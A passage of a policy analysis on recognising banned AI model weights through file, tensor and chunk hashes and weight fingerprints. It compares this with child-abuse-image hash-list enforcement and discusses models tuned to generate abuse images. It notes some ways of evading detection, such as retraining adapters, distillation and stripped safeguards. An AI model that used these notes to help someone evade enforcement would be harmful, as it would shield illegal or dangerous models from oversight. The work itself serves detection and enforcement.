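Exact matching can still recognize the unchanged parts of an altered model if an operator hashes the parts separately. Developers usually split a large model into several files, called shards, so changing one shard leaves the hashes of the others intact. Each file groups its weights into tensors, which are tables of numbers that each do one job in one layer. Common file formats begin with an index of the tensors, so a program can hash each one without running the model. It can also ignore the format, cut the file into small chunks and hash those. Content-defined chunking places each cut where the nearby bytes form a certain pattern, so the cuts fall at the same points in the content even if somebody inserts data earlier in the file.

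Storage companies use these methods to avoid keeping the same data twice. The table shows how well they would probably work after some ordinary changes to a model.

| Change | Shard hashes | Tensor hashes | Chunk hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming the files | All match | All match | All match |
| Repackaging the same numbers in another file layout | Fail | All match | Most match |
| Fine-tuning a few layers | Match for shards without those layers | Match for the other layers | Match for the other layers |
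| Adding words to the vocabulary | Match for unaffected shards | Match except for the vocabulary tables | Most match, including parts of the vocabulary tables |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | Fail | Few or none match | Few match |
| Quantizing the whole model | Fail | Few or none match | Few or none match |

Wang and colleagues measured how much duplicate data each method finds in 1,742 randomly sampled repositories from five model families. Whole-file hashing identified 3.8 per cent of the data as duplicate, tensor hashing 11.1 per cent and chunk hashing 12.1 per cent. Chunk hashing produced 222 million hashes, compared with 452,000 for tensor hashing, and ran at 52 megabytes a second instead of 1,350. Tensor hashing therefore looks like the better choice for a hub, since it finds almost as much duplicate data with far fewer hashes and runs much faster.

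Even tensor hashing misses most of the resemblance between related models. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed exact duplicate tensors from 2,890 models, which reduced their total size from 44.86 terabytes to 40.11. Storing many of the remaining tensors as differences from similar ones saved another 70.5 per cent. Compressing each model on its own saved only about a third, so much of the extra saving came from similarities that exact hashes cannot detect.

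Quantized versions of a model sometimes match each other even though they no longer match the original. In a public repository of several quantized versions of Google's Gemma 2, removing duplicate tensors reduced the total size from 191 gigabytes to 93. An enforcer who had hashed one of those versions could therefore recognise parts of others.

A lawful model can also produce a partial match. If someone makes a prohibited model by fine-tuning a few layers of a lawful one, most of its tensors will also appear in the lawful original and in thousands of harmless models derived from it. Some tensors contain only ones or zeros and could appear in almost any model. A list of banned tensors would have to leave out both kinds.

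Labels cannot reliably identify altered weights either. Lan and colleagues found that only 25.8 per cent of Hugging Face's repositories name a base model, and that users sometimes copy or edit this information in ways that make it wrong.

### Adapters

An adapter separates the change from the model it alters. For a table of weights W, a typical adapter stores two thin tables, B and A, and the software uses

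W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If the narrow side of B and A is 16, a common setting, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 388 of the 1,742 repositories held adapters, which together took up only 20 gigabytes of 20 terabytes.

Suppose the base model is a lawful image generator and the adapter makes it produce abuse images. The base file is unchanged, so its hash is the same as every lawful user's. Listing that hash would flag all of them, so the list should contain only the adapter's hash. That hash will no longer match if somebody trains the adapter further. Merging the adapter into the base produces a full-sized model whose file matches neither original, though any tensors the adapter didn't change still match the lawful base.

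### Finding verbatim copies

Exact matching works well on unaltered files, which are common. Of the 5.69 million files that Wang and colleagues counted, 1.18 million were exact duplicates, often because users had re-uploaded a popular model unchanged. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, which depends only on the contents. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how SHA-256 hashes helped locate models that users had copied from Civitai to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model".

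The checks also need little time or memory. Wang and colleagues' server searched for duplicate files at 6.5 gigabytes a second. At that rate, it would process all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 in about four minutes. A million SHA-256 hashes fit into 32 megabytes, and a hub can check a new upload against all of them almost instantly.

Officials could add the hashes of altered versions to the list as they find them. They could also run common quantization programs on a banned model and list the resulting hashes in advance. Those hashes would match only files made with the same software and settings. But many users download a ready-made quantized file, and every unaltered copy of that file has the same hash.

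## Can a banned model be recognised after it has been altered?

An altered model can usually be recognised if the checker can read its weights and compare them with the original's. Fine-tuning or quantization changes a file's hash, but the new weights still resemble the originals, and a weight fingerprint measures that resemblance. Researchers have used such fingerprints to trace models to their ancestors after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. The fingerprints miss distilled and independently retrained models, even those with the same abilities as the original, because their weights aren't derived from the original's.

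### How a random start survives training

Before training, a developer sets the model's weights to random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called the seed. Training then adjusts the weights in many small steps, and the random start influences which parts of the model develop which functions. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which responds to some pattern in the input. At the start, these units differ only in their random weights. If unit 12 happens to respond slightly to French words, training may strengthen that response until the unit specialises in French. In a model with a different seed, unit 3,408 might specialise in French instead.

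Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights, so the unit at a given position normally keeps its function and most of its weights. Two models trained separately on the same data may develop similar units, but in unrelated positions. If two models have similar units in the same positions, they probably share an ancestor.

The seed affects a model's behaviour even before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained language models and recorded which token each one predicted next. One model, with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, predicted the same token for 10.2 per cent of the longest inputs. The same design with another seed favoured a different token. They found that these biases persist through training, and used them to tell apart models that differed only in their seeds.

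### A statistical test for a shared start

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this idea into a formal test. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the evidence has to overturn, is that two models began from independent random weights:

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, and ⊥ means they are statistically independent. Independence depends only on the random initialisation, so two models with different seeds are independent even if they learned from identical data.

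The test needs to know how much resemblance would arise by chance. It makes T copies of the first model, each with its hidden units in a random order. Because the units were interchangeable at the start, training could equally well have produced any of these orders. The test then compares every copy with the second model and calculates

p = (1 + b) / (T + 1)

where b is the number of shuffled copies that resemble the second model at least as closely as the original does. With 99 copies and none closer than the original, p is 0.01. Independent models would give a result that low only once in a hundred tests.

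Reaching much smaller p-values this way would take an enormous number of copies, so the team devised a shortcut. A program measures how similar each hidden unit in one model is to each unit in the other, using either their weights or their responses to the same text. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In related models, unit 1 should mostly pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows that order:

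r = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₕ²) / [h(h² − 1)]

where h is the number of hidden units and each d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. Suppose that a layer has five units and the pairing swaps only units 3 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so r is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 would score 0.9 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result about 4 per cent of the time. A layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units, which makes a close match by chance practically impossible. The test converts r into a p-value for each layer and combines the layers into a single result.

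These p-values are exact if the banned model's training procedure treated all hidden units alike, as standard procedures do. The guarantee against false matches holds however the suspect model was made, so an enforcer who knows how the banned model was trained doesn't have to trust the suspect model's maker.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the tests identified all 69. The shortcut's p-values for related pairs were typically below 10⁻³⁰⁷, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. When the team compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the shortcut gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88.

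One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 through 750 billion tokens of further training, or 37.5 per cent of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. If a single company had done all that further training, the result would count as a new model under the European Commission's one-third rule, even though the test still links it to Llama 2.

The team also examined Miqu, a model with 70 billion weights from the French company Mistral that somebody leaked online. The test traced it to Llama 2 70B, again with a p-value at the limit of computer arithmetic. Two other models of the same design gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. Mistral's chief executive had already acknowledged in 2024 that the company retrained the leaked model from Llama 2, so the case is also a check on the method.

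A harder check for false alarms used two new models with the same design and training data but different seeds and data order. The team compared them at four points in training, using four versions of the test. The lowest of the 16 results was 0.027, which is not unusual among that many.

### Dropping the assumptions

The exact test works only on models with the same design. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that works across different designs and assumes nothing about training. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two lists of incoming weights and multiplies their results. The second test pairs units in one model with units in the other twice, once using each list. The two pairings should match if the models are related and differ if they are not.

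Nobody has proved that the result is an exact p-value. The team checked it on the 141 unrelated pairs, where the results spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would. For every related pair, the result was almost zero. This is good evidence that the test works, but 141 pairs are too few to show whether a result of one in a million occurs only once in a million comparisons.

The second test can also show which parts of a model came from another. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified the layers of the larger model that Meta had probably kept. Within the first layer, it matched the 8,192 remaining hidden units to units scattered throughout the original 14,336. If a ban covered only descendants that had inherited a minimum share of a banned model, evidence like this could help a court estimate how much a model had inherited.

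### Fingerprints from tables of weights

Other methods summarise whole tables of weights. Multiplying a list of numbers by such a table stretches it more in some directions than in others, and the table's singular values are the amounts of stretch. A table that triples horizontal distances and leaves vertical ones alone has singular values of 3 and 1. According to earlier research cited in *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning mainly affects the directions with small singular values and leaves the large ones stable.

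Most of these methods focus on attention, the part of each layer that determines which earlier words matter. Attention uses four tables called query, key, value and output. Different weights can carry out the same calculation, so the methods look for quantities that depend on the calculation itself.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *HuRef*, introduced an early version. The simpler of its two scores, as *AttnDiff* (2026) defines it, treats all the weights as one long list and computes

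similarity = (θ₁ · θ₂) / (‖θ₁‖ ‖θ₂‖)

The numerator multiplies corresponding weights and adds up the results, and the denominator removes the effect of overall size. Identical models score 1, and unrelated ones usually score about 0. HuRef's second score combines each model's attention tables with the table that represents words, then compares the results.

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first lines up the two models' internal dimensions using their word tables, then compares their query and key tables layer by layer. In a test on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, it scored every related pair above every unrelated one, even when one model had been trained on as many as 5.5 trillion further tokens. HuRef scored a random related pair above a random unrelated one 95.7 per cent of the time.

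GhostSpec, the method in *Ghost in the Transformer*, multiplies each model's query table by its key table and its value table by its output table, then compares the singular values of the products. If the models have different numbers of layers, it searches for the best alignment between them. On 55 pairs of models it reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means no missed matches or false alarms. Wang, Ma and colleagues chose the cutoff that worked best on those same pairs, so GhostSpec would probably be less accurate on new models.

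*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reduces the query and key tables from a model's first eight layers to a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers. It counts two models as related if the distance between their fingerprints is below 24.

The table compares Llama 2 7B with four of its descendants and one unrelated model. A descendant should have a high HuRef or GhostSpec score and a low SELF distance. The HuRef figures are for that method's second score, and the ones for the descendants come from the comparison in *SELF*.

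| Model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | HuRef score | GhostSpec score | SELF distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | Light fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Llemma | Heavy further training | 0.23 | 0.95 | 12.7 |
| Sheared-Llama 2.7B | Pruning, then more training | 0.46 | 0.90 | 9.8 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B | Heavier pruning, then more training | 0.35 | 0.89 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | −0.07 | 0.00 | 57.4 |

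HuRef can recognise a model after light fine-tuning but not after heavy training or pruning. In a separate test, it gave Llama 2 and an unrelated DeepSeek model a similarity score of 0.38, which is higher than its score for Llama 2 and Llemma, a model derived from Llama 2. On those figures, any cutoff low enough to catch Llemma would also flag the DeepSeek model.

The newer methods do better, though some of their margins are narrow. SELF measured a distance of 23.3 for the 1.3B Sheared-Llama before its makers retrained it, just inside the cutoff of 24. The closest unrelated model in the main test had a distance of 34.5. GhostSpec gave Llama 2 and the unrelated OPT 6.7B a similarity score of 0.50, while its weakest match in the table scored 0.89.

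Quantization affects fingerprints much less than it affects hashes. Four-bit versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 scored within 0.02 of the originals on SELF's scale. GhostSpec also recognised a merged version of Llama 2, with a score of 0.98.

### Trace

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, proposed a simpler fingerprint called Trace. For each table of weights W, it calculates

t(W) = √tr(WᵀW) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

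where σ₁ to σₙ are the singular values. The quantity tr(WᵀW) is also the sum of the squares of all the weights, so the calculation is quick. The four-weight spam filter from the discussion of hashing shows why it tolerates small changes. The original weights give a t of 1.13, the quantized ones 1.11 and the fine-tuned ones 1.14, although the three hashes had nothing in common.

A single number could easily match by accident, so Trace calculates t for seven kinds of table in every layer. For each kind, it measures how closely the rise and fall of t across the layers agrees between the two models. The final score is the average of these seven correlations:

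S(A, B) = (1/7) × [corr(τ₁(A), τ₁(B)) + … + corr(τ₇(A), τ₇(B))]

where τ₁(A) is the list of t values for the first kind of table in model A, and so on.

Chen, Shang and Liu report results on more than 110 pairs of models, but half are repeats with a little random noise added to the weights, which leaves 57 distinct pairs. Without the noise, the 20 pairs with a common base scored at least 0.997. Ten pairs from the same series but of different sizes, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, scored no higher than 0.930, and 27 unrelated pairs scored no higher than 0.622. Related models still scored 1.000 after quantization to eight or four bits, after pruning of 10 to 30 per cent of the weights, and after a merger of two fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model.

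That merger was an easy case because both of the merged models had the same base model. The result doesn't show how small a banned model's contribution could be before the method failed to detect it.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

In the summer of 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community used a similar fingerprint to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*). Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Developers can make such a model by duplicating parts of an ordinary one and training the result further, a process called upcycling.

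Yoon and colleagues measured the standard deviation, or spread, of the weights in each attention table and compared how it changed from layer to layer in different models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867 for the query tables, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Patterns in another part of the layers also matched closely. As a check, they examined an earlier Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one, and found that the pattern had survived the upcycling.

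Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation in July 2025. It said that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, that the design contained important innovations of its own, and that the team had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

Later research weakens the statistical argument. Chen, Shang and Liu applied the same kind of statistic to their own pairs of models and found that it often failed to distinguish unrelated models from models in the same series. Five of the 27 unrelated pairs scored above 0.927, and the highest reached 0.956. The two papers may have scaled their scores differently, so the comparison is only approximate. These scores are probably high because the spread of weights often changes gradually from the first layer to the last. Two lists that both rise will correlate even if the models have nothing else in common.

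Trace and the Pangu statistic should nearly agree on the attention tables if each table's weights average about zero, because its standard deviation is then t divided by a constant. But in the later results for Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, the Pangu statistic gave 0.93 and Trace gave 0.23. Trace also includes three other kinds of table, but their correlations would have to average about −0.7 to explain the gap. Other researchers should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on either number in court.

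In the 2026 test, the statistic distinguished pairs of models with a common base from all the others, but the pairs with a common base scored at least 0.997, well above Pangu's 0.927. Upcycling and heavy further training might explain Pangu's lower score. GhostSpec, which measures something different, also found that Pangu's closest relatives were Qwen2.5 14B and a fine-tuned version of it. Wang, Ma and colleagues called this a potential connection that needs further evidence. Together the results make descent from Qwen plausible, but they would be a weak basis for convicting someone of possessing a prohibited model.

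### Fingerprints from answers, and planted marks

If someone offers a model through a website without revealing its weights, a checker can only study its answers. LLMmap, for example, sends a model a set of questions and converts the replies into a list of numbers to compare with those of known models. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that differences in the random seed or in the order of the training data leave statistical patterns in the text a model writes.

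A model's answers are much less reliable evidence of descent than its weights. Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to the next token. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but by that measure it was further from Llama 2 than two unrelated models were. In GhostSpec's tests, a method based on similar probabilities gave Llama 2 and the unrelated Qwen2.5 7B a score of 0.997. Ordinary fine-tuning also makes a descendant harder to recognise by changing how it answers.

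*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's weights to extract the internal pattern linked to one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. The method can compress this pattern into a 512-bit code, which would be as easy to share and compare as an image hash. But the code depends on the model's safety training, and the method is also meant to reveal tampering with that training. It may therefore be less dependable for recognising copies whose users have removed the safeguards, which are among the copies enforcers would most want to find.

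Developers can also plant a mark before release, either by training the model to give a preset reply to a secret prompt or by hiding a pattern in the weights. An investigator could use the secret prompt to check a hosted model without seeing its file. A separate mark for each version could distinguish a banned model from a related lawful one. However, marks require the developer's cooperation, which the maker of an illegal image generator has no reason to give, and they come too late for models that are already public. Zeng and colleagues add that marks can reduce a model's quality and may not survive heavy further training.

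### Relatives, distillation and retraining

If a banned model was fine-tuned from a lawful one, its weight fingerprint, like its tensor hashes, would also match the lawful original and its harmless descendants. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. Weight fingerprints therefore suit a ban on a base model and everything derived from it, but are much less useful against one harmful branch of a lawful family.

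A second measure from Chen, Shang and Liu might help. It compares the directions in which each table stretches its input most. The measure was 0.976 after they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,200 examples and 0.889 after they used 52,000. But quantizing a Qwen model to four bits reduced it to 0.357 without any new training, so a low value shows that the weights have changed but not why.

Distillation leaves even less to compare. If a developer trains a model with its own random start on a banned model's outputs, the two count as independent because no weights passed between them. Published results can give the opposite impression because some distilled models also inherit weights. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen on outputs from its own R1. SELF and Trace both matched this model to its base model, with a distance of 3.4 and a score of 0.999 respectively,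 by detecting the Qwen weights. If R1 were illegal and Qwen lawful, these fingerprints would match the distilled model to the lawful one.

For the same reason, comparing weights wouldn't settle whether Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3, even if Anthropic gave an investigator its weights. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as records of requests to Anthropic's service. A model that another team retrains independently doesn't match either, but in that case the negative result is correct.

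### Checking a whole hub

Whoever sets up a fingerprint check needs lawful access to a copy of the banned model, but a hub might not need to keep that copy. With SELF, officials could distribute the 4,096 numbers that represent the model, and the hub could compare them with the fingerprint of each upload. The hub would still have to read the suspect weights. It already holds the files that people publish there, but checking private storage would intrude on users' privacy.

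Computing power would probably not be the main obstacle. AWM compares two models in under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. At 30 seconds each, checking Hugging Face's 2.75 million repositories against one banned model would take about 955 days on one card, or roughly a day on a thousand. Very large models would take longer, but many repositories hold small models or none.

False alarms are a bigger uncertainty. AWM made no mistakes on 90 unrelated pairs, but a method with a 3.3 per cent error rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. A 3.3 per cent rate would mean about 90,000 false alarms across the whole hub. The true rate may be far lower, but none of these studies is large enough to show it.

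The exact version of Zhu and colleagues' test could avoid this problem for models that share the banned model's design. An enforcer could require a p-value below one in ten billion and expect fewer than 0.001 false matches across the whole hub. Real descendants in the team's experiments had p-values far below that threshold. For models with other designs, the hub could use a fast fingerprint to choose suspects and the second test to check them more closely. A person should review the remaining matches before the hub removes anything.

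The evidence is also narrow in other ways. These studies tested language models, while the British offence concerns image generators, which often have a different structure. The largest models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments had 70 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 40 times as many. A fingerprint that survives ordinary fine-tuning, pruning and quantization may not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

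## How does enforcement against child abuse material work, and how much of it transfers?

A hash or fingerprint is useful only if people check files against it and act on the matches. The largest system for doing this with illegal files targets child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Trained people classify images, charities share the hashes, companies compare uploads with them and report matches, and police follow up some of the reports. The software could check other kinds of file, but the system also relies on features of abuse images that most banned models would lack.

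### From discovery to a hash list

Suppose an analyst at Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) finds an abuse photograph on a public website. The IWF works to get it taken down, and one of its 14 image assessors examines it. The assessor records each child's apparent age and sex and grades the severity from C to A (most severe). Software then computes a hash of the photograph. According to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, a separate team of five checks the grading for accuracy and consistency.

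IWF staff assessed 451,210 reports in 2025, including the results of their own searches, and confirmed that 311,610 of them (69 per cent) contained CSAM or led to it (*Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*, 2026).

Even trained assessors cannot classify every picture. In 2025, assessors examined more than 600,000 files from the British police's database of abuse images and judged a significant proportion to be non-criminal. Many fell short of the legal threshold, and in others nobody could be certain the person was a child. Older teenagers are the hardest to judge, so the IWF often asks police or other hotlines to confirm their ages.

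By the end of 2025 the IWF's list held 3,224,085 hashes, including 317,101 from that year, and 54 member organisations subscribed to it (the IWF's *All-time hash data*). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a largely government-funded American charity, keeps a bigger list of more than 12.1 million hashes, which 78 companies have chosen to receive (NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*). Its analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash.

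### From a match to an arrest

Suppose somebody later uploads the same photograph to an American cloud service that uses one of these lists. The service's software matches the file by an exact hash or a perceptual one such as PhotoDNA. The company removes the file, usually suspends the account, and sends what it knows about the user to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting system.

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Companies sent more than 99 per cent of the reports, and five companies accounted for over three quarters. NCMEC counted only 48 per cent of the images and 28 per cent of the videos as unique. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Hash matching lets staff skip files they have already labelled and concentrate on new ones, which may show a child who is still in danger.

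NCMEC then tries to work out where the user is and which police force should receive the report. In 2025, 77 per cent of reports involved users outside the United States, 9 per cent involved users inside it, and the rest had no known origin. NCMEC has police contacts in 170 countries and territories. It also sends companies notices asking them to remove material it learns about. It sent more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average.

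NCMEC classed more than 18.8 million reports as referrals, meaning the company had given police enough information to act on. It classed 4.5 million as informational, because they contained too little information or concerned an image that had already gone viral. Together the two figures exceed the total of 21.3 million reports, so NCMEC apparently counts some reports more than once. For 2022 it considered only 49 per cent of reports actionable.

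Police investigate far fewer reports than they receive. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at NCMEC and online platforms. They found that officers struggle to decide which reports to investigate first. Two reports may each describe one user uploading one image, with nothing in them to show that one will lead nowhere and the other to somebody who is abusing a child. Companies make this harder by omitting important details or reporting memes that technically count as CSAM but that people shared as a joke or in outrage.

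An officer who pursues a report may need several warrants or subpoenas to identify the user, and then another warrant to search the user's home. Estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest range from 5 to 7.6 per cent. One officer estimated that 3.8 per cent of his state's reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or contact with a child who was being blackmailed over sexual images. These figures come from testimony and interviews, cover only the regional task forces that handle such crimes, and don't show how many arrests end in a conviction.

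### Why American law requires reports but not searches

Under section 2258A of the U.S. Code, a provider that becomes aware of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to NCMEC. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. But the section does not require providers to monitor their users or the content of their communications.

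Congress had a constitutional reason not to require companies to search. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. If a statute ordered companies to search their customers' files, courts might treat them as agents of the government, and defendants could then try to have the evidence excluded. Stanford CIS (2020), from the university's centre for internet law, credits the law's careful drafting with avoiding this problem so far. It cites an appeals court ruling that the law contains no provision on whether or how the email provider AOL should scan messages.

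Defendants have had more success arguing that NCMEC itself is part of the government. The Second Circuit federal appeals court agreed in a case about the messaging app Kik, but still admitted the evidence because Kik had scanned the account independently (Mondaq's *Second Circuit clarifies that independent actions taken by ECSPs*).

Appeals courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company has matched by hash but nobody there has viewed. The Ninth Circuit required one for email attachments that Google had flagged, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* explains. In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit ruled against police in Virginia in a similar case, *United States v. Lowers*. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2026), the court held that users do not give up protection against the police by letting a provider scan their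 files. Grossman and colleagues found that many police forces now get a warrant before viewing such files, which delays their search for the most serious cases.

Most large services scan even though American law doesn't require it. They don't want to store abuse images, and they would lose users and advertisers if they became known for hosting them. Some also operate in countries with stricter rules. Britain's codes of practice require certain services to use hash matching, and the regulator Ofcom has extended that requirement to more sites, including pornography services (IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*). Reports of abuse material relating to EU countries fell after EU law first prohibited voluntary scanning in December 2020. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* puts the fall at about 58 per cent in the period before legislators passed an exemption.

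Legislators could apply the same rule to model hubs, requiring them to report prohibited models they find but not to search for them. This would probably produce fewer reports than the rule does for abuse images. A hub has a strong interest in removing abuse images, but a capable general-purpose model attracts users, so the hub might prefer not to find out that the model is illegal.

### How banned weights compare with abuse images

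The table compares abuse images with models tuned to produce them and with general-purpose models that a government bans for a dangerous ability, such as helping to make biological weapons.

| Question | Abuse image | Model tuned to produce abuse images | Dangerous general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is possession wrong in itself? | Yes | Yes, on much the same grounds | No, the objection is to the risk |
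| Are there identifiable victims? | Yes, if it shows a real child | Often | Not before somebody uses it to cause harm |
| Can a trained person recognise it on sight? | Usually | From its outputs or its description, but not from the weights | No |
| Does the file stay stable as it spreads? | Fairly | Often, if users share it as a finished adapter | No, users routinely alter it |
| Do lawful users have a reason to hold it? | Very few | Very few | Many |
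| Do states agree on the ban? | Broadly | Only partly | No |

Possession of an abuse image is wrong in itself because each copy prolongs the harm to the child in it. The IWF's *The horror and the heartbreak* (2024) describes a survivor it calls Olivia. Police rescued her in 2013, when she was eight, but people still trade pictures of her abuse. Survivors have told the IWF they fear being recognised. Storing a general-purpose model without running it harms nobody in this way. A legislature could still ban possession as a precaution, as many do with explosives, but it would have to justify the ban by the likelihood and scale of future harm.

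Assessors can classify child abuse images quickly because they recognise them on sight. In 2025 the IWF's 14 assessors assessed 600,000 police files, more than 40,000 each. No similar team could judge dangerous models that quickly, because each model needs specialist testing. Officials would have to do the testing centrally and send hubs a list of hashes and fingerprints, and moderators could not easily notice a mistake in the list.

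Abuse images usually change only slightly as they spread, because people who collect them mostly want to keep the picture intact. Perceptual hashes can therefore match many of the copies. Downloaders routinely alter models, so a hub would need weight fingerprints as well as hashes.

The lack of lawful uses also makes enforcement against abuse images simpler, because a service that finds one rarely has to ask why the customer has it. With a dangerous general-purpose model, the holder might be a safety researcher, a company using it for accounting, or a security team like the one at Hugging Face that analysed an attack with GLM 5.2. If the law exempted any of them, a match would no longer be enough to show a crime. A related difficulty arises with the Cooper Davis Act, an American bill that would extend the reporting system to drug crimes. Park (2025) argues in the *Columbia Law Review* that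 this extension raises new constitutional issues. Software can compare a photograph with a list, but a message about pills could be an illegal sale, a question about a prescription or a joke.

International agreement matters because most CyberTipline reports concern users abroad. Interpol has a shared standard for the clearest cases, called the Baseline, and the IWF states that material meeting it is illegal in all 196 member countries. Police in Brazil or Germany can therefore act on an American report, since the file is illegal there too. No such agreement exists for general-purpose models. If the United States banned Kimi K3 and China did not, police in Shanghai who received an American report about a user there would have no crime to investigate.

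### Models that produce abuse images

The analogy holds best for models tuned to produce abuse images. Britain's new section 46A will make it illegal to possess such models. In 2024, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) reported that a user of a dark web forum had shared a page of models of 128 named victims. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told MPs the following year that each model was trained on one victim (IWF's *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool* (2025)).

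The IWF also found a free, downloadable model of Olivia. Its maker had trained it on pictures that the IWF had spent years trying to remove. The model harms her in the same way as the photographs, because people use it to produce new images of her. Since it can produce unlimited images, deleting one model may prevent more harm than deleting one picture.

Enforcers could handle such models much as they handle images. Many are adapters, and makers who want other offenders to download them have to describe what the adapters produce. An authorised assessor could check the description and, where necessary, run the model to confirm it. The IWF or a similar body could then add the file's hash to a list, and hubs and file hosts could block exact copies without weighing the holder's reasons for having them. Retrained or merged adapters would still not match a list of cryptographic hashes.

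The IWF recorded 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025 (*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). It put 65 per cent of the 2025 videos in category A, the most severe, compared with 43 per cent of videos of real children. It also assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). These counts depend partly on where its analysts look, and the IWF warns against treating them as a measure of how common the material is worldwide. AI-generated material is still a small share of what it finds.

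NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI in 2025, but 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division, which had detected suspected CSAM in training data and supplied nothing police could act on. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down most of the rest. More than 145,000 reports involved people using AI tools to alter existing abuse files, and over 7,000 involved people generating or possessing AI-made material. At least 133,000 more lacked enough information to show how anyone had used AI.

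Hash lists are also less effective against new AI-generated images, because an image has no hash on any list until somebody finds and classifies it. By then, the same model may have produced thousands more. Grossman and colleagues expected a large influx of such images to make the CyberTipline's problems much worse. This is a strong argument for targeting the models as well as the images, since blocking one model file could prevent many images that someone would otherwise have to review.

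### Does imperfect enforcement still help?

Every removal of an abuse image does some good because the harm grows with the number of people who see it. Grossman and colleagues add that removal also protects people who would otherwise come across such images by accident. Reports of these images lead to few arrests, but blocking uploads still reduces the harm.

Even if one surviving copy of a dangerous general-purpose model could be enough for a catastrophe, the number of copies can still matter, because a copy does no damage until someone misuses it. Suppose that n people hold the model and that each independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

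P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100,000 holders and p at one in a million, P is about 9.5 per cent. If a ban drives away 90,000 of them at random, P falls to about 1 per cent, so the ban removes nearly nine tenths of the risk. But if p is one in a thousand, a catastrophe is almost certain with either number of holders, though the ban might delay it. Partial enforcement therefore helps most when very few holders would ever cause a catastrophe.

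The calculation assumes that dangerous people are as likely to give up the model as harmless ones, which is probably too optimistic. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 100,000 holders would attempt an attack, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The total risk is again about 9.5 per cent. If the ban persuades nine in ten of the harmless holders to give up the model but only one in ten of the dangerous ones, the risk falls only to 8.6 per cent, even though 89 per cent of all holders have given it up.

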